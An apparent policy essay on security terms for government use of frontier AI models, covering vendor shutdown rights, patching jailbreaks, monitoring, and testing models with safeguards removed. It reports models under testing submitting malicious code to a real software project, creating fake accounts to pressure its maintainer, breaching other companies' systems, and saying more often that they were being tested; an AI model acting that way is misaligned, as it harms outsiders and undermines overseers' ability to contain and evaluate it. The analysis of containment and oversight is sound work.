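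In both cases the company could presumably cancel the access, but an internal or restricted model may have weaker safeguards than any model on sale. The risk also depends on how many passwords exist, and companies probably hold most of those for restricted models. By early June, Anthropic was extending Mythos to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Strict rules at CAISI would not stop a careless contractor at one of those organisations from exposing its access.

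### Who should be able to switch a model off?

NSPM-11 tells agencies to make sure that no vendor can disable a system they depend on, or change it without the government's approval. The case for this requirement is strong. Defense One reports that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June during the export control dispute. A copy on the NSA's own machines would have kept working.

Attackers can also exploit a vendor's access. In 2020, investigators found that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, a company whose network software many federal agencies used. Thousands of customers had installed the updates because they trusted the supplier. If Osprey's maker can change the Pentagon's copy at will, someone who breaks into the maker's systems can change it too. An approval step gives the government a chance to notice a malicious change.

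However, the vendor may be the first to learn of a problem. Its commercial customers use Osprey for millions of tasks a day, so a new jailbreak will probably appear in commercial use before it reaches a secret network. A delay in patching the classified copy then becomes dangerous, because an attacker who knows about the public patch can work out what it fixed and try the old weakness on any unpatched copy.

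The memorandum leaves room for patches that the government approves. It also calls for systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor them and take corrective action. If the vendor can't monitor the model, the agency must. The agency's monitors would be good at spotting a leak of secrets, but less likely to recognise a jailbreak that the vendor has seen repeatedly elsewhere. They also have little reason to report their own agency for using Osprey in a way the contract forbids.

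A contract could separate these powers. The vendor could send patches for government staff with security clearances to test and install within, say, three days, and the agency could send back reports of attacks with the secret details removed. The vendor could not shut the model off, but it would learn enough to repair it. The unpublished contracts may contain something like this. OpenAI's known terms leave the vendor more power than this arrangement would, because they give OpenAI control of its own filters.

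### Testing without safeguards

Evaluators remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, so the test environment must prevent the harm that the safeguards would otherwise prevent. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI's British counterpart, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards off and internet access on. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

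It then replayed the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. A written instruction to leave outsiders alone would therefore be a poor substitute for a closed network.

Developers have also had trouble containing their models. OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, and Anthropic later disclosed three such intrusions by its own models (Forlini, 2026, *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Meta then became the third large laboratory to report that one of its models had breached another company during safety testing (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). A developer that hosts a test itself may therefore contain it no better than a government would.

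The obvious way to stop Osprey from writing to a stranger's software project is to cut its internet connection. Classified test environments are already cut off from the internet, so the clause on classified testing in CAISI's agreements is more useful than it looks. Osprey could still attack other computers on the same network, so the evaluators would want to keep it away from anything valuable.

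However, isolation makes the test less realistic. Hackers spend much of their time looking things up and trying them on real systems, so a model confined to a small copy of the internet may score lower than it would on the real one. It may also notice that the environment is a copy. In the British replays, newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested, so it's hard to know how they would behave with a real target. An evaluator can compromise by letting the model read from the internet while a person approves anything it tries to send. That is slow, and the reviewer may become careless after approving hundreds of harmless requests.

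CAISI must have made some choice about this, but it hasn't published its rules. The British test shows that the danger is real, but not how CAISI sets up its own tests. Outside researchers are working on common terms. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on 39 experts from laboratories, governments and independent evaluators.

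### Has pressure weakened the security terms?

It is reasonable to fear that a company that can't easily refuse an official's request may also find it hard to insist on strong security protections. A case in which a developer asked for a security condition, and either got it or was refused, would help test this.

OpenAI's Pentagon agreement of February 2026 is the best example of a developer getting a security condition. It limits deployment to the cloud, which keeps the weights off drones and other equipment that an enemy might capture. OpenAI also kept its filters and a role for its cleared staff. It won these terms on the day the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic expired, when the department badly needed another supplier. This suggests that pressure doesn't always weaken security, though OpenAI was in an unusually strong position.

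The pressure on Anthropic in June had more mixed effects on security. The export controls led it to add a new filter to Fable 5, which strengthened one safeguard against misuse, and Forlini describes the government as working with the company to "fortify security" before the models returned. But Anthropic also promised officials more early access and replacement safeguards to test, so more people would handle unreleased work. It isn't known what protection the company asked for in exchange.

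OpenAI, Google and xAI decided to lift their ordinary safeguards on the military's unclassified systems, which is the closest example of a security condition being lost. Anyone who steals a soldier's password to those systems may get a model that refuses fewer requests than the public version. The Pentagon was pressing all three companies at the time to accept any lawful use of their models. But none is known to have asked to keep its safeguards and been refused, and a desire for the military's business would explain the decision equally well.

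Nobody has reported a change to the August framework's security rules at a developer's request. Three developers reportedly commented on a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on the day of the briefing that they hadn't seen the framework's details. Both could be true if officials had discussed ideas without sharing the text.

Little can be inferred from the lack of evidence of security conditions, because most of the bargaining is secret. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and that the NSA examines them more closely than the public knew. The companies and the government could easily have agreed on a security condition in private.

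Neither the government nor Osprey's maker wants Chinese intelligence to get the weights, and officials gave fear of foreign military intelligence as the reason for the June controls. Officials therefore have little reason to use threats to weaken the security around the weights. The two sides disagree much more about who can shut the model off and who may read the logs, and NSPM-11 makes the government's position on both policy. If pressure does weaken security, it will probably be because a vendor gives up the monitoring it would need to detect theft or misuse of its model.
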